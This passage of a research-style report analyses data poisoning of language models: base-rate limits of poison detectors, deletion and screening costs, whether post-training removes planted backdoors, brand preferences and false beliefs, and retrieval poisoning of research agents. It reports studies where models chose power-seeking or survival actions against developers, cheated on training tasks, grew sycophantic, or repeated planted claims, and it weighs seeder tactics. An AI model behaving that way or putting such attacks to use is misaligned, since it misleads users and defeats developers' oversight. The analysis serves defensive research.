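In a hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, 2,500 are seeded. A detector that catches 99 percent of the seeded documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 2,475 seeded documents and about 10 million others, so about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be seeded.

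Catching the last 1 percent of seeded documents would hardly change that ratio. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent document in four million. Axelsson likewise concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector is. He imagined a small office network that logs a million events a day, 20 of them from break-ins. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, even a detector that caught every break-in could raise a false alarm on only about one event in 100,000. In the published results he reviewed, several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher. Seeded documents in the corpus example are 80 times rarer than break-in events in his network.

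Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more events without a matching rise in break-ins. The same may happen as training corpora grow. If a backdoor needs the same number of documents in a corpus ten times larger, only one in 40,000 flagged documents will actually be poisoned.

At one minute per document, checking 10 million flags would take about 83 working years. A large developer could pay for that, but the work would probably be useless. Each reviewer would see a seeded document about once every eight working days and would have to recognize it among thousands of harmless ones. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. These flags would be wrong more than 99.9 percent of the time.

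### Deleting without reading

A developer can delete every flagged document without checking which flags are right, whereas a security officer has to investigate alarms because shutting out an innocent user does real harm. Deleting all 10 million flagged documents would remove 0.1 percent of the corpus and leave 25 seeded documents. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to create even a simple backdoor, so 25 would probably have no effect.

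Losing a random 0.1 percent of the text is negligible compared with what developers already delete. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes three simple rules that together removed about 22 percent of the text in a test, while the models' average benchmark score rose by about 1 percent. The developers then kept only 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to make FineWeb-Edu.

Suppose the whole corpus is worth $1 billion to the developer and every document is worth the same. Deleting 10 million innocent documents then costs $1 million, or about $400 for each seeded document removed. The true cost is probably lower, since most web pages are easy to replace. The developer loses the same $1 million whether the corpus has 2,500 seeded documents or 250,000, and if the corpus grows, the loss remains 0.1 percent of it. Seeded documents are so rare that human review is hopeless, but their rarity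 does little to weaken deletion as a defense.

### When deletion is expensive

This argument assumes that the wrongly flagged documents are ordinary ones. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. A detector could therefore wrongly flag every Wikipedia article and still meet a false-positive limit of 0.1 percent, although no developer would accept that loss. A developer would have to check the sites, subjects and languages of the flagged documents before deleting anything.

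Small languages are especially exposed to wrong flags. Suppose that 20 million of the 10 billion documents are in one language, and that half of the wrong flags fall on them because the detector was trained mainly on English. That language then loses a quarter of its documents, even though the corpus loses only 0.1 percent. Existing filters already affect some topics more than others. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favored pages on education and history and cut pages on business, entertainment and travel, where many brand recommendations would appear.

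Uneven errors can even help the seeder. A detector trained on stories from the Pravda network might also flag the fact-checks that quote them. If it removed 90 percent of the false stories and 95 percent of the fact-checks, the ratio of false stories to fact-checks would double. To defend against seeded beliefs, the developer therefore needs to know the detector's error rate on the subject in question as well as its average error rate.

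A seeder can also place more documents if doing so is cheap enough. Ten times as many would leave 250 after deletion, enough for the simple backdoor, and a hundred times as many would leave 2,500. But the hundredfold campaign would be easier to notice, because one flag in 41 would be correct instead of one in 4,000.

### How good detectors are

The 99 percent detection rate in the example may well be too high. Most published tests of poison detectors use fine-tuning data, where the datasets are small and the base rates much higher, and some of the results are poor. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. The test covered three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Even though about one example in 51 was poisoned, most configurations found no poisoned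 examples, because the poisoned ones looked like ordinary exercises and answers.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a similar failure for a method that deletes the examples a model predicts worst, on the theory that poisoned examples are harder to learn than clean ones. Deleting half of a 10,000-example dataset removed only 48 percent of the poisoned examples, about what random deletion would remove. The attack taught the model to refuse requests, which it learned more easily than writing answers. Deleting the text that a detector like this flags isn't worthwhile at any base rate, because it removes about the same share of clean text as of seeded text.

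Attacks that use strange text are easier to stop. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that common defenses stopped standard fine-tuning attacks. But none of the 11 defenses they tried on the data reliably stopped their own attack, though audits of the finished model sometimes caught it. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on models trained on images and captions, describes filtering as an arms race in which attackers adapt their examples to each new detection method.

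Seeders who publish on the web usually know less about a developer's defenses than these attackers did, but belief seeding needn't look strange. A detector could check for false statements, but language models have trouble judging them. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a corpus in which software labeled every document by subject, type and quality. Its developers tested a 32-billion-parameter model by comparing its labels with those of two leading commercial models. On a random sample, agreement was lowest on whether a document was technically correct, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 for broad subject. Even a perfect accuracy check would pass a true but one-sided recommendation of Citroën.

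A developer could measure both error rates by adding a few thousand seeded documents of its own to a copy of the corpus, running the detector and counting how many of them it flags. The share of the remaining documents that it flags would be a close estimate of *w*, because almost none of them are seeded. The estimate of *d* would hold only for seeded text like the developer's own. Axelsson notes that in the largest test of intrusion detectors then available, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems.

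### Judging sites instead of documents

Axelsson also raised the difficulty of choosing how much data a detector should examine before deciding. A single web page gives a detector little evidence, but a site or a campaign may give it a lot.

Suppose the 10 billion documents come from 100 million sites with 100 pages each, and the 2,500 seeded documents fill 25 of those sites. The base rate is still one in four million. But suppose the developer flags a site only if the detector flags at least five of its pages. An unseeded site has 0.1 wrongly flagged pages on average, so if the errors are independent, only about seven unseeded sites will reach five. All 25 seeded sites will too, making about 32 flagged sites, which one person could check in a day. Even a detector that caught only 20 percent of seeded pages would flag about 20 pages on each seeded site.

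However, Ostendorff's finding that about half the variation in quality scores lies between sites suggests that a detector's errors would also cluster by site rather than occur independently. If one innocent site in 10,000 had a style that triggered the detector on most of its pages, 10,000 innocent sites would be flagged along with the 25 seeded ones. Deleting them all without review would remove only about 0.01 percent of the corpus, provided they were ordinary sites.

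*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar argument about hackers, who are such a small share of users that a user who sets off an alarm may still be more likely to be innocent. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. A developer could likewise drop a site only after it had been flagged several times over successive crawls.

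Judging whole sites works well against a seeder who owns them, but badly against one who posts comments on other people's sites. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied would be spread over many unrelated sites, so a site might have only one. The developer could extract comments and screen them separately from the articles. Only 3.4 percent of crawled pages had comments. If the corpus has a similar proportion and the seeder uses only comments, screening just those pages raises the base rate of seeded pages about thirtyfold.

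A developer can also look for campaigns that span many sites. A backdoor's trigger phrase has to appear repeatedly, so a phrase that was absent from older crawls and now appears on 250 unrelated sites is suspicious. A new film's title can spread the same way, but a person can rule it out in seconds. Documents that seed a belief are harder to group, because they needn't share any wording and honest people may be making the same claims. Investigators then need evidence from outside the text, such as the shared server that exposed the Pravda network.

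### What the computing costs

FineWeb-Edu's small classifier took 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s to score 15 trillion tokens. *Essential-Web v1.0* used a half-billion-parameter model to label 23.6 billion documents, which took about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD MI300Xs, or roughly a week on 512 of them.

The table compares these jobs with two that use the 32-billion-parameter model and with training a model. The GPU-hours for the first two are reported figures. The next two are calculated from the larger model's speed of 1.4 documents a second on each chip. The last is scaled up from a figure in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), where training an 8-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens took 3,905 H100 hours. The prices are based on $2 per hour for either chip.

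| Job | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Score 15 trillion tokens with a small classifier | 6,000 | $12,000 |
| Label 23.6 billion documents with a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 90,000 | $180,000 |
| Label the same documents with a 32-billion-parameter model | 4.7 million | $9.4 million |
| Label 10 million flagged documents with that model | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| Train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 730,000 | $1.5 million |

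Scoring the corpus with the small classifier costs less than 1 percent as much as training even this fairly small model on it. Running the 32-billion-parameter model on every document would cost several times as much as the training. But the cost of screening doesn't depend on the size of the model being trained. If training costs rise in proportion to parameters, training a 400-billion-parameter model on the same text would cost about $73 million, and screening every document with the 32-billion-parameter model would add around an eighth to that. The largest developers can therefore afford much more careful screening than small ones.

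A dedicated detector might also cost less than these labeling jobs. *Essential-Web v1.0* made its labeling 50 times faster by replacing the 32-billion-parameter model with the small one, but the smaller size accounted for only a factor of 3.6. Most of the rest came from cutting the average output from 791 tokens to 51. A version that classified documents directly instead of writing out labels was another 2.7 times faster. A poison detector needs to output only a score, so it could work the same way.

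Running the detector may thus be easier than training it. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from a large model's grades for 460,000 pages, and the model could judge educational value from the text. Poison may be harder to recognize. To train a detector for it, a developer would need either a large model that could recognize seeded text or many confirmed examples.

### Screening in stages

Developers can save money by running a cheap detector on every document and a better one only on the documents it flags. For the hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, the half-billion-parameter model would need about 40,000 GPU-hours, and the 32-billion-parameter model would need another 2,000 to check the 10 million flagged documents. Running the larger model on the whole corpus would take about 2 million GPU-hours.

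Corpus builders already search for good text in stages. *Essential-Web v1.0* used its labels to pick out 116 million documents on mathematics, then ran a specialized classifier on only those.

The savings depend on how many documents the first stage passes on. In one test from the same paper, a simple word-based classifier had to keep 48 percent of a crawl sample to find 98.5 percent of known mathematics pages. With that first stage, the expensive model would still have to process about half the corpus. On a similar sample, the half-billion-parameter model found 97.6 percent of such pages while keeping only 0.5 percent. Seeded text may be harder to filter for because, unlike mathematics pages, it may be disguised.

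A second stage also makes mistakes. Suppose it clears 99 percent of the 10 million innocent documents and confirms 95 percent of the seeded ones. The developer then deletes only about 100,000 innocent documents, and one in 44 deleted documents is seeded. But 149 seeded documents remain in the corpus, compared with 25 if the developer had deleted everything the first stage flagged. In the 250-document experiment, seeding 100 documents failed, and nobody tested 149.

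The second stage can therefore leave the developer worse off when honest text is cheap. It is more useful for scarce text, such as encyclopedia articles or pages in a small language, where each wrongful deletion matters. It also lets the developer set the first stage to flag more text. Flagging 1 percent of the corpus instead of 0.1 percent might catch subtler seeding, and the larger model would need about 20,000 GPU-hours to check the flagged text.

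These calculations assume that the two stages make different mistakes. If the developer trained the small model to imitate the large one, as the builders of both corpora did for their own labels, both models may misclassify the same text. A second stage that used different evidence, such as a site's links or registration records, would probably help more than a larger model applied to the same text.

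### Working back from the model

A developer who notices something odd in a finished model's output can search the training corpus for the source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that traces a model's outputs back to trillions of training tokens. Such a search avoids much of the base-rate problem because it starts with a particular output. If a model repeats a false story about a politician and 5,000 documents in the corpus mention the story, a team could read them all. Even if only 250 of them were seeded, the base rate would be one in 20 instead of one in 40 million.

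But somebody has to notice the output first, which is unlikely for a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger. If a user does stumble on the trigger, searching for that exact phrase should find the seeded documents quickly. A small shift in preference is harder to trace. A model that recommends Citroën slightly more often than before may never produce a sentence that matches any seeded page, and each recommendation could just as well have come from an honest review.

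## Whether later training removes what was seeded

Seeded text that gets past every filter changes only the pretrained model, which few people use directly. Developers first turn that model into an assistant through post-training, which they would do even if no one had seeded the corpus. If post-training also erases what the seeder planted, the seeder has wasted the money and the developer gets the defense at no extra cost. How much it erases seems to depend on what the seeder planted and on whether the developer knows what to correct.

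### Preferences

Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, with no seeded text, removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues had planted in their models. For the highest dose, the table shows how many points further each model leaned toward the seeded brand than an unseeded model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
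| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

A seeder can get past many filters by posting more text, but posting more hardly changed the shift that remained in the largest model after fine-tuning. In the smallest model, a hundred times as much seeded text raised the remaining shift from 1.8 points to 7.4.

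The format of the seeded text also affected how much of the shift survived fine-tuning. Passages without chat labels, which look most like real web comments, moved the largest pretrained model by 18.2 points. After fine-tuning, that model favored the seeded brand very slightly less than its unseeded counterpart did. Passages labeled as questions and answers left a shift of 2.2 points after fine-tuning.

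The models are tiny by commercial standards, and Graf and colleagues tried only one training recipe, which made two passes through the examples and used none of the reinforcement learning that large developers add. They also relied on ready-made statements, and a model that gives two of them equal probability might still name Citroën first when somebody asks what to buy. With so few test questions, a remaining shift of two or three points could be noise.

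### Backdoors

Early results on backdoors conflict. Souly and colleagues report that in the 2024 pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor survived both fine-tuning and a further stage that trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The backdoor for harmful requests mostly didn't survive. One likely reason is that safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests but none of how to respond after a strange phrase.

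In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when it saw a trigger, for instance by writing code with security holes. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data, so the result may not apply to documents on the web.

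Souly and colleagues tested how a backdoor holds up when training continues on clean text. They gave the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model an English-to-German backdoor in three ways, each spreading the seeded samples differently over the training batches. All three versions of the backdoor worked almost every time at first, then weakened slowly and at different speeds over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. One weakened faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, and the researchers don't claim to know why.

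In a related run with five seeded batches near the end of pretraining, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. If the first thousand steps lowered it by ten points, for example, the next ten points might take ten thousand. Right after seeding, the model also sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger, which might have exposed the backdoor. Clean training soon stopped these false alarms, while the real trigger still worked much of the time.

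Training against the behavior worked far better. Souly and colleagues wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. Training on 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, though not to zero. Training on 2,000 almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, whether or not they had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instruction examples.

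The examples targeted the unwanted German and didn't depend on the trigger. A developer who knows what a backdoor does could therefore repair the model without knowing what sets it off. However, answering in the wrong language is an easy fault to describe. The GPT-3.5 backdoor may also have been unusually easy to remove, because the team had planted it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which probably adjusts only a small number of weights. The repair training, which Souly and colleagues call "simulated alignment", was much simpler than a large developer's post-training.

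### How a model expects AI to behave

Some seeders hope to shape how a model predicts AI systems, including itself, will behave. The main evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, discarding about 9 percent of the corpus. For others, they added synthetic articles, papers and stories in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. These roughly 7.5 million documents made up about 1 percent of the corpus.

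They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. They then put every model through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. For the last column, they told the model in the prompt that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

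| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the web contained | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Bad behavior added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad behavior added at the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Good behavior added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Good behavior added at the very end | 0.9% | 9.4% |

Most of the effect of text about well-behaved AI survived post-training. The model's rate of misaligned actions was 35 points below the ordinary model's before post-training and 24 points below it afterwards. The effect of hostile text depended on when it was added. When the researchers spread it through the whole of training, the finished assistant chose misaligned actions less often than one that had seen only ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognize bad behavior may be easier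 to train out of it. When they added hostile text only in the last billion tokens, about a third of its effect survived post-training.

A web seeder can't normally choose when a page is used in training. But many developers save their best text for a late stage called midtraining, so a page that scores well with quality classifiers might be used when it has more influence. The quantity of text is a greater obstacle. The experiment used seven and a half million documents, more than the Pravda network published in 2025, and lost none to filters. The last-stage version used a tenth as much synthetic text, and the models reached roughly their final scores early in midtraining, so less text might have been enough.

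Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, but it had much less effect than dense, factual-sounding accounts of what an AI did and why. A second set of stories, about a virtuous character with an invented name, improved a model's choices when the prompt identified the model as that character. This is some evidence that a seeder could shape the reputation of one named assistant without changing what a model predicts about AI in general.

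What was seeded in this experiment persisted partly through training aimed at other problems. The safety examples in the post-training data mostly covered misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the scenarios tested deception and the pursuit of power. Three finished models from other developers scored between 8 percent (Olmo 2) and 19 percent (Llama 2) under the same prompt, so post-training can do better than the ordinary model's 33.5 percent. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of their training helped. The test was also multiple choice, and the team could afford only one training run per version.

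*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that an assistant is a blend of characters from its training corpus, "lightly anchored by post-training", and proposes adding a well-behaved character from the start. If that works, developers will have a reason to put large amounts of their own text about AI into pretraining, and a seeder's few thousand pages would have to compete with it.

### False facts

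A user who disputes a seeded claim may not change the model's answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 false claims, one at a time. For each, they had a language model write 40,000 varied documents consistent with the claim and mixed in as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The retrained model used the false temperature in code for a smart oven, and the error affected its estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget.

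Telling such a model that somebody had just trained it on a falsehood, and that it should reason from first principles, only slightly reduced its belief. Most of the false beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer thinking made no consistent difference. False beliefs that contradict basic knowledge held up less well. For example, a model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

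Slocum and colleagues planted these facts after post-training, so their experiment doesn't show whether post-training would have removed them. It does show that a developer can't rely on a model to notice and discard plausible falsehoods by reasoning more. If 40,000 documents can install a false baking temperature, a similar number should let the developer restore the true one, which the rest of the corpus supports. Writing those documents would cost about $100 at the quarter of a cent per article that Alber and colleagues paid. However, Slocum and colleagues didn't try removing a belief that somebody else had planted.

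### What the developer has to know

All the successful repairs described so far began with knowledge of the fault. A developer might learn of a fault from a user's complaint or from a journalist who has exposed a campaign. Without that knowledge, the developer can only train and test the model broadly, and recent work gives reasons to distrust both methods.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that had become misaligned in a wide range of situations after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The more GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were then trained on helpful and harmless answers, the better they did on standard tests. But both models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt had a coding context, even after the largest amount of this training. A developer that ran only the standard tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

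*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts a similar finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model learned to cheat on its training tasks and then began to misbehave more generally. Standard post-training made it safe in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. A set of documents that broke the association between that kind of cheating and being a bad actor did remove the wider misbehavior, but the researchers needed a theory of what had gone wrong to write them. In both studies the fault came from later training rather than from the web, so they are better evidence that a repair can seem complete when it isn't than of how often a seeded fault would survive one.

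The effects of pretraining data can also reappear after later training. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers pretrained small models on artificial tasks with different shares of misaligned data, trained them to behave well, then trained them for eight steps on bad examples of one task. For an easy task, the share of misaligned data in pretraining hardly affected how widely the bad behavior spread, but for a hard task, a larger share made it spread further relative to its strength on the original task. The shares ranged from about a third of the data to all of it, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of seeding a few hundred web pages.

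Some methods are meant to improve a model without anyone having to identify what is wrong with it. Consistency training, for example, rewards a model for giving similar answers to related questions. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven versions on 108 models with deliberately implanted faults. The training generally reduced cheating and broad misalignment but increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They didn't test brand preferences, but a mild, steady preference for Citroën is already consistent, so this kind of training seems unlikely to remove it.

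Correcting a known fault also carries risk. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then tested in settings where the same behavior was wrong. On gender equality, misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4 percent to between 29 and 51 percent, depending on the model. On privacy, they rose from at most 2.4 percent to between 12 and 31 percent. A developer that taught its assistant never to prefer one carmaker might find that the assistant had also stopped saying which of two medicines works better. The developer would need to test for such side effects, which may well take more effort than writing the examples.

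### The price of repair

Graf and colleagues write that fixing a model with poisoned pretraining data "may require retraining models from scratch", and DFRLab saw no other remedy. Each training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or $40,000 at the $2 an hour used in the last section. The table estimates the cost of each repair by scaling that figure by the amount of text the repair involves. It does the same for the 400-billion-parameter model from the last section, which would cost about $73 million to train on 15 trillion tokens. This generously assumes that the larger model needs no more corrective text than the smaller one.

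| Repair | Tokens | 6.9-billion model | 400-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective documents at the end of pretraining | 1 billion | $73 | $4,900 |
| Broad fine-tuning | 4 billion | $290 | $19,000 |
| Repeating midtraining | 50 billion | $3,600 | $240,000 |
| Retraining from scratch | all | $40,000 | $73 million |

These costs cover only computing, and investigators and testers cost money too. A developer that returns to the pretrained model to add corrective documents must also repeat post-training, which at the largest developers is far more elaborate than 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the added text lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four points, which a commercial developer would notice. Even so, the computing for a targeted repair could cost thousands of times less than retraining.

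Retraining is not always the only way to remove what was seeded. Untargeted fine-tuning removed most of the planted brand preference, and a modest number of targeted examples nearly eliminated a backdoor. In *Alignment Pretraining*, corrective text added late in pretraining lowered the share of misaligned choices from 44.7 percent to 0.9 percent before post-training. However, that model had previously been trained only on ordinary web text. *Alignment Pretraining* did not test the same treatment on a model that had also been trained on millions of hostile documents.

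Retraining a model from scratch without the seeded documents may be the only way to be sure that the documents' effect is gone, because after any other fix an untested prompt might still bring it out. But the developer has to find the documents first, since retraining on the same corpus would restore the fault. Once it has found them, it can usually identify the planted claim or trigger and train the existing model against it for much less money.

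Retraining is most useful when a developer has good reason to fear some text in its training data but can't work out what the text was meant to do. Even then, a developer that will soon train a new model anyway can often wait. It can patch the current model and delete the suspicious documents before the next run, at almost no extra cost. Waiting is harder to justify if the model controls something dangerous, or if its weights are already public, since the developer can't make other people install the patch.

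Filtering out text before training also works better for some subjects than for others. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, as showing that strict filtering can leave a model knowing very little about a chosen technical topic. This is useful when a developer doesn't want its model to have that knowledge, but it doesn't help with subjects an assistant has to know about, such as cars or elections. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing most text about AI helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well.

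### What a frontier developer could test

None of this evidence comes from seeding the pretraining data of a model as large as those companies now sell, and larger models could keep either more or less of what was seeded. In the brand experiment, the larger models kept less of the seeded preference. But Ji and colleagues (2025), cited by Tice and colleagues, found that models resist later training and drift back toward what they learned in pretraining, and this effect appears to be stronger in larger models.

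A large developer could test whether later training removes seeded material by planting harmless backdoors in a real training run, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, along with preferences for invented products and a few false but trivial facts. It would then apply its full post-training, including reinforcement learning, and check for each planted item after every stage. Testers should ask the model for advice in ordinary conversation, in coding sessions and in longer tasks where it acts as an agent, because training that removes an item in one setting can leave it in another.

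Two teams should then try to remove the planted behavior, one with a list of what was planted and one without. If the team without the list did nearly as well, ordinary post-training and testing would be a strong defense, and seeders would be wasting much of their money. If that team missed most of the planted items while the other removed them easily, developers would do better to spend on finding out what has been seeded than on more post-training. Both teams should finally fine-tune their repaired models on a little unrelated text to see whether any of the planted behavior comes back.

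## Seeding the training corpus or the search results

A seeder who targets search results can ignore post-training, because the assistant reads the page when it answers. But the page has to come up in the right search and influence the model's answer every time somebody asks.

### A hoax about hot dogs

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, created the hot-dog hoax mentioned earlier. In early 2026 he spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website, which few people visit. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot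 Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

Germain had picked a very easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for it is a flat line, so he had nobody to compete with. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, who did have a competitor, tried to take the title from him with her own article and failed. Germain thinks she failed mainly because his BBC story and a few blog posts had repeated his claim by then. If he is right, the BBC story may have helped the hoax even though it said the claim was false.

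Germain says he also found companies influencing AI answers about medical products and personal finance, where a false answer can harm people. Those subjects have more competition, so his own test doesn't show how hard they are to influence.

### A sentence in a forum thread

The Cornell study mentioned earlier, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), is a better test because it covers subjects that many people write about. It examined agents that run many searches for one question and then write a report with citations. Three open-source agents were given 176 questions on 11 topics, such as how to cancel Comcast service or where to eat brunch. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages they retrieved were on sites where users post the content, such as Reddit and YouTube. The agents also retrieved the same few pages repeatedly.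 One retrieved the same video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons.

A seeder therefore only needs to find a thread that most searches on the topic return, without guessing how a user will phrase a question. To simulate this without posting anything, the researchers intercepted the agents' search results. For each topic, they chose the user-written page that came up most often and edited its snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or business.

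| Agent | Search returned the page | Report named the invention | Named it, if the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The success rate of 38 to 51 percent in the paper's abstract comes from the last column. A seeder would care more about the middle column, because a page that the search doesn't return has no effect.

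The test favored the seeder in two ways. The researchers chose each page using searches the agents had already run on the same questions, and they made sure the snippet included the planted words, whereas a search engine might show a different part of the thread. In a second test, which dropped the snippet assumption, they added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, on three pages per topic, and 18 to 31 percent of the reports named the invention. The planted text was at most 4 percent of what the agents retrieved. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might be harder to fool.

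Success also varied by topic. When the search returned the planted snippet, agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 percent of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies, but they didn't test this. After moderators of supplement forums reported real attacks of this kind, the researchers asked one agent 460 questions about supplements, and it named a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports.

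The planted text was hard to detect. It was slightly more fluent than real comments, so a filter for odd-looking text would have removed real comments instead. Having a language model check every user-written page would increase the number of model calls by 7 to 11 percent, but the study doesn't measure how much planted text this would catch.

Blocking user-written sites altogether stops the attack. Blocking eight of them, including Reddit and Wikipedia, lowered the average quality score of one agent's reports only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers warn that the score may miss much of what forum posts contribute. Still, only 3 of the 748 citations from OpenAI's commercial research agent were to such sites, compared with 623 of 5,157 from Google's. OpenAI may already be filtering them out, or its search may rarely return them.

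### Google's rule on AI answers

Search companies can also act against the seeder's pages. Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, and it may rank offending sites lower or remove them from the results. Google published the change on May 15, 2026, and described it as a clarification that its existing policies cover AI answers, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

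This gives Google clear grounds for demoting a page like Germain's. A planted comment is harder to deal with, because demoting the whole thread would also punish the people who wrote the rest of it. Google's rule on site reputation doesn't help much, since its list of acceptable practices includes forums and press-release services. Its link spam rule covers forum comments with keyword-stuffed links, but the sentences in the Cornell test needed no link.

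Google told the BBC that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were "99% spam-free", according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*. Even if that is true on average, the share of spam could be much higher for obscure subjects. Google's rule also covers only its own search, so assistants that use other search engines may still find a page that Google has removed.

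### Two audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network publishes on a scale no hoaxer could match, but the two best-known audits of its effect on chatbots disagree. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. On April 22, 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland.

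| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The other chatbot answers NewsGuard tested debunked the claim (48.2 percent) or were inconclusive (18.2 percent), according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The 12 percent figure comes from Riddle Russia, which counts 56 answers with direct links.

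The audits differ far more on how often chatbots repeat false claims than on how often they link to the network. Alyukov's team asked 13 questions. Three were about famous claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the answers to those linked to the network. On the ten narrower questions, five of them taken from NewsGuard, 34 of 320 answers (about 11 percent) did, which is very close to NewsGuard's figure. Most of those 34 answers warned the user that the claims were unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, but about a third presented them as one side of "conflicting reports". Only four used the links to support a false claim.

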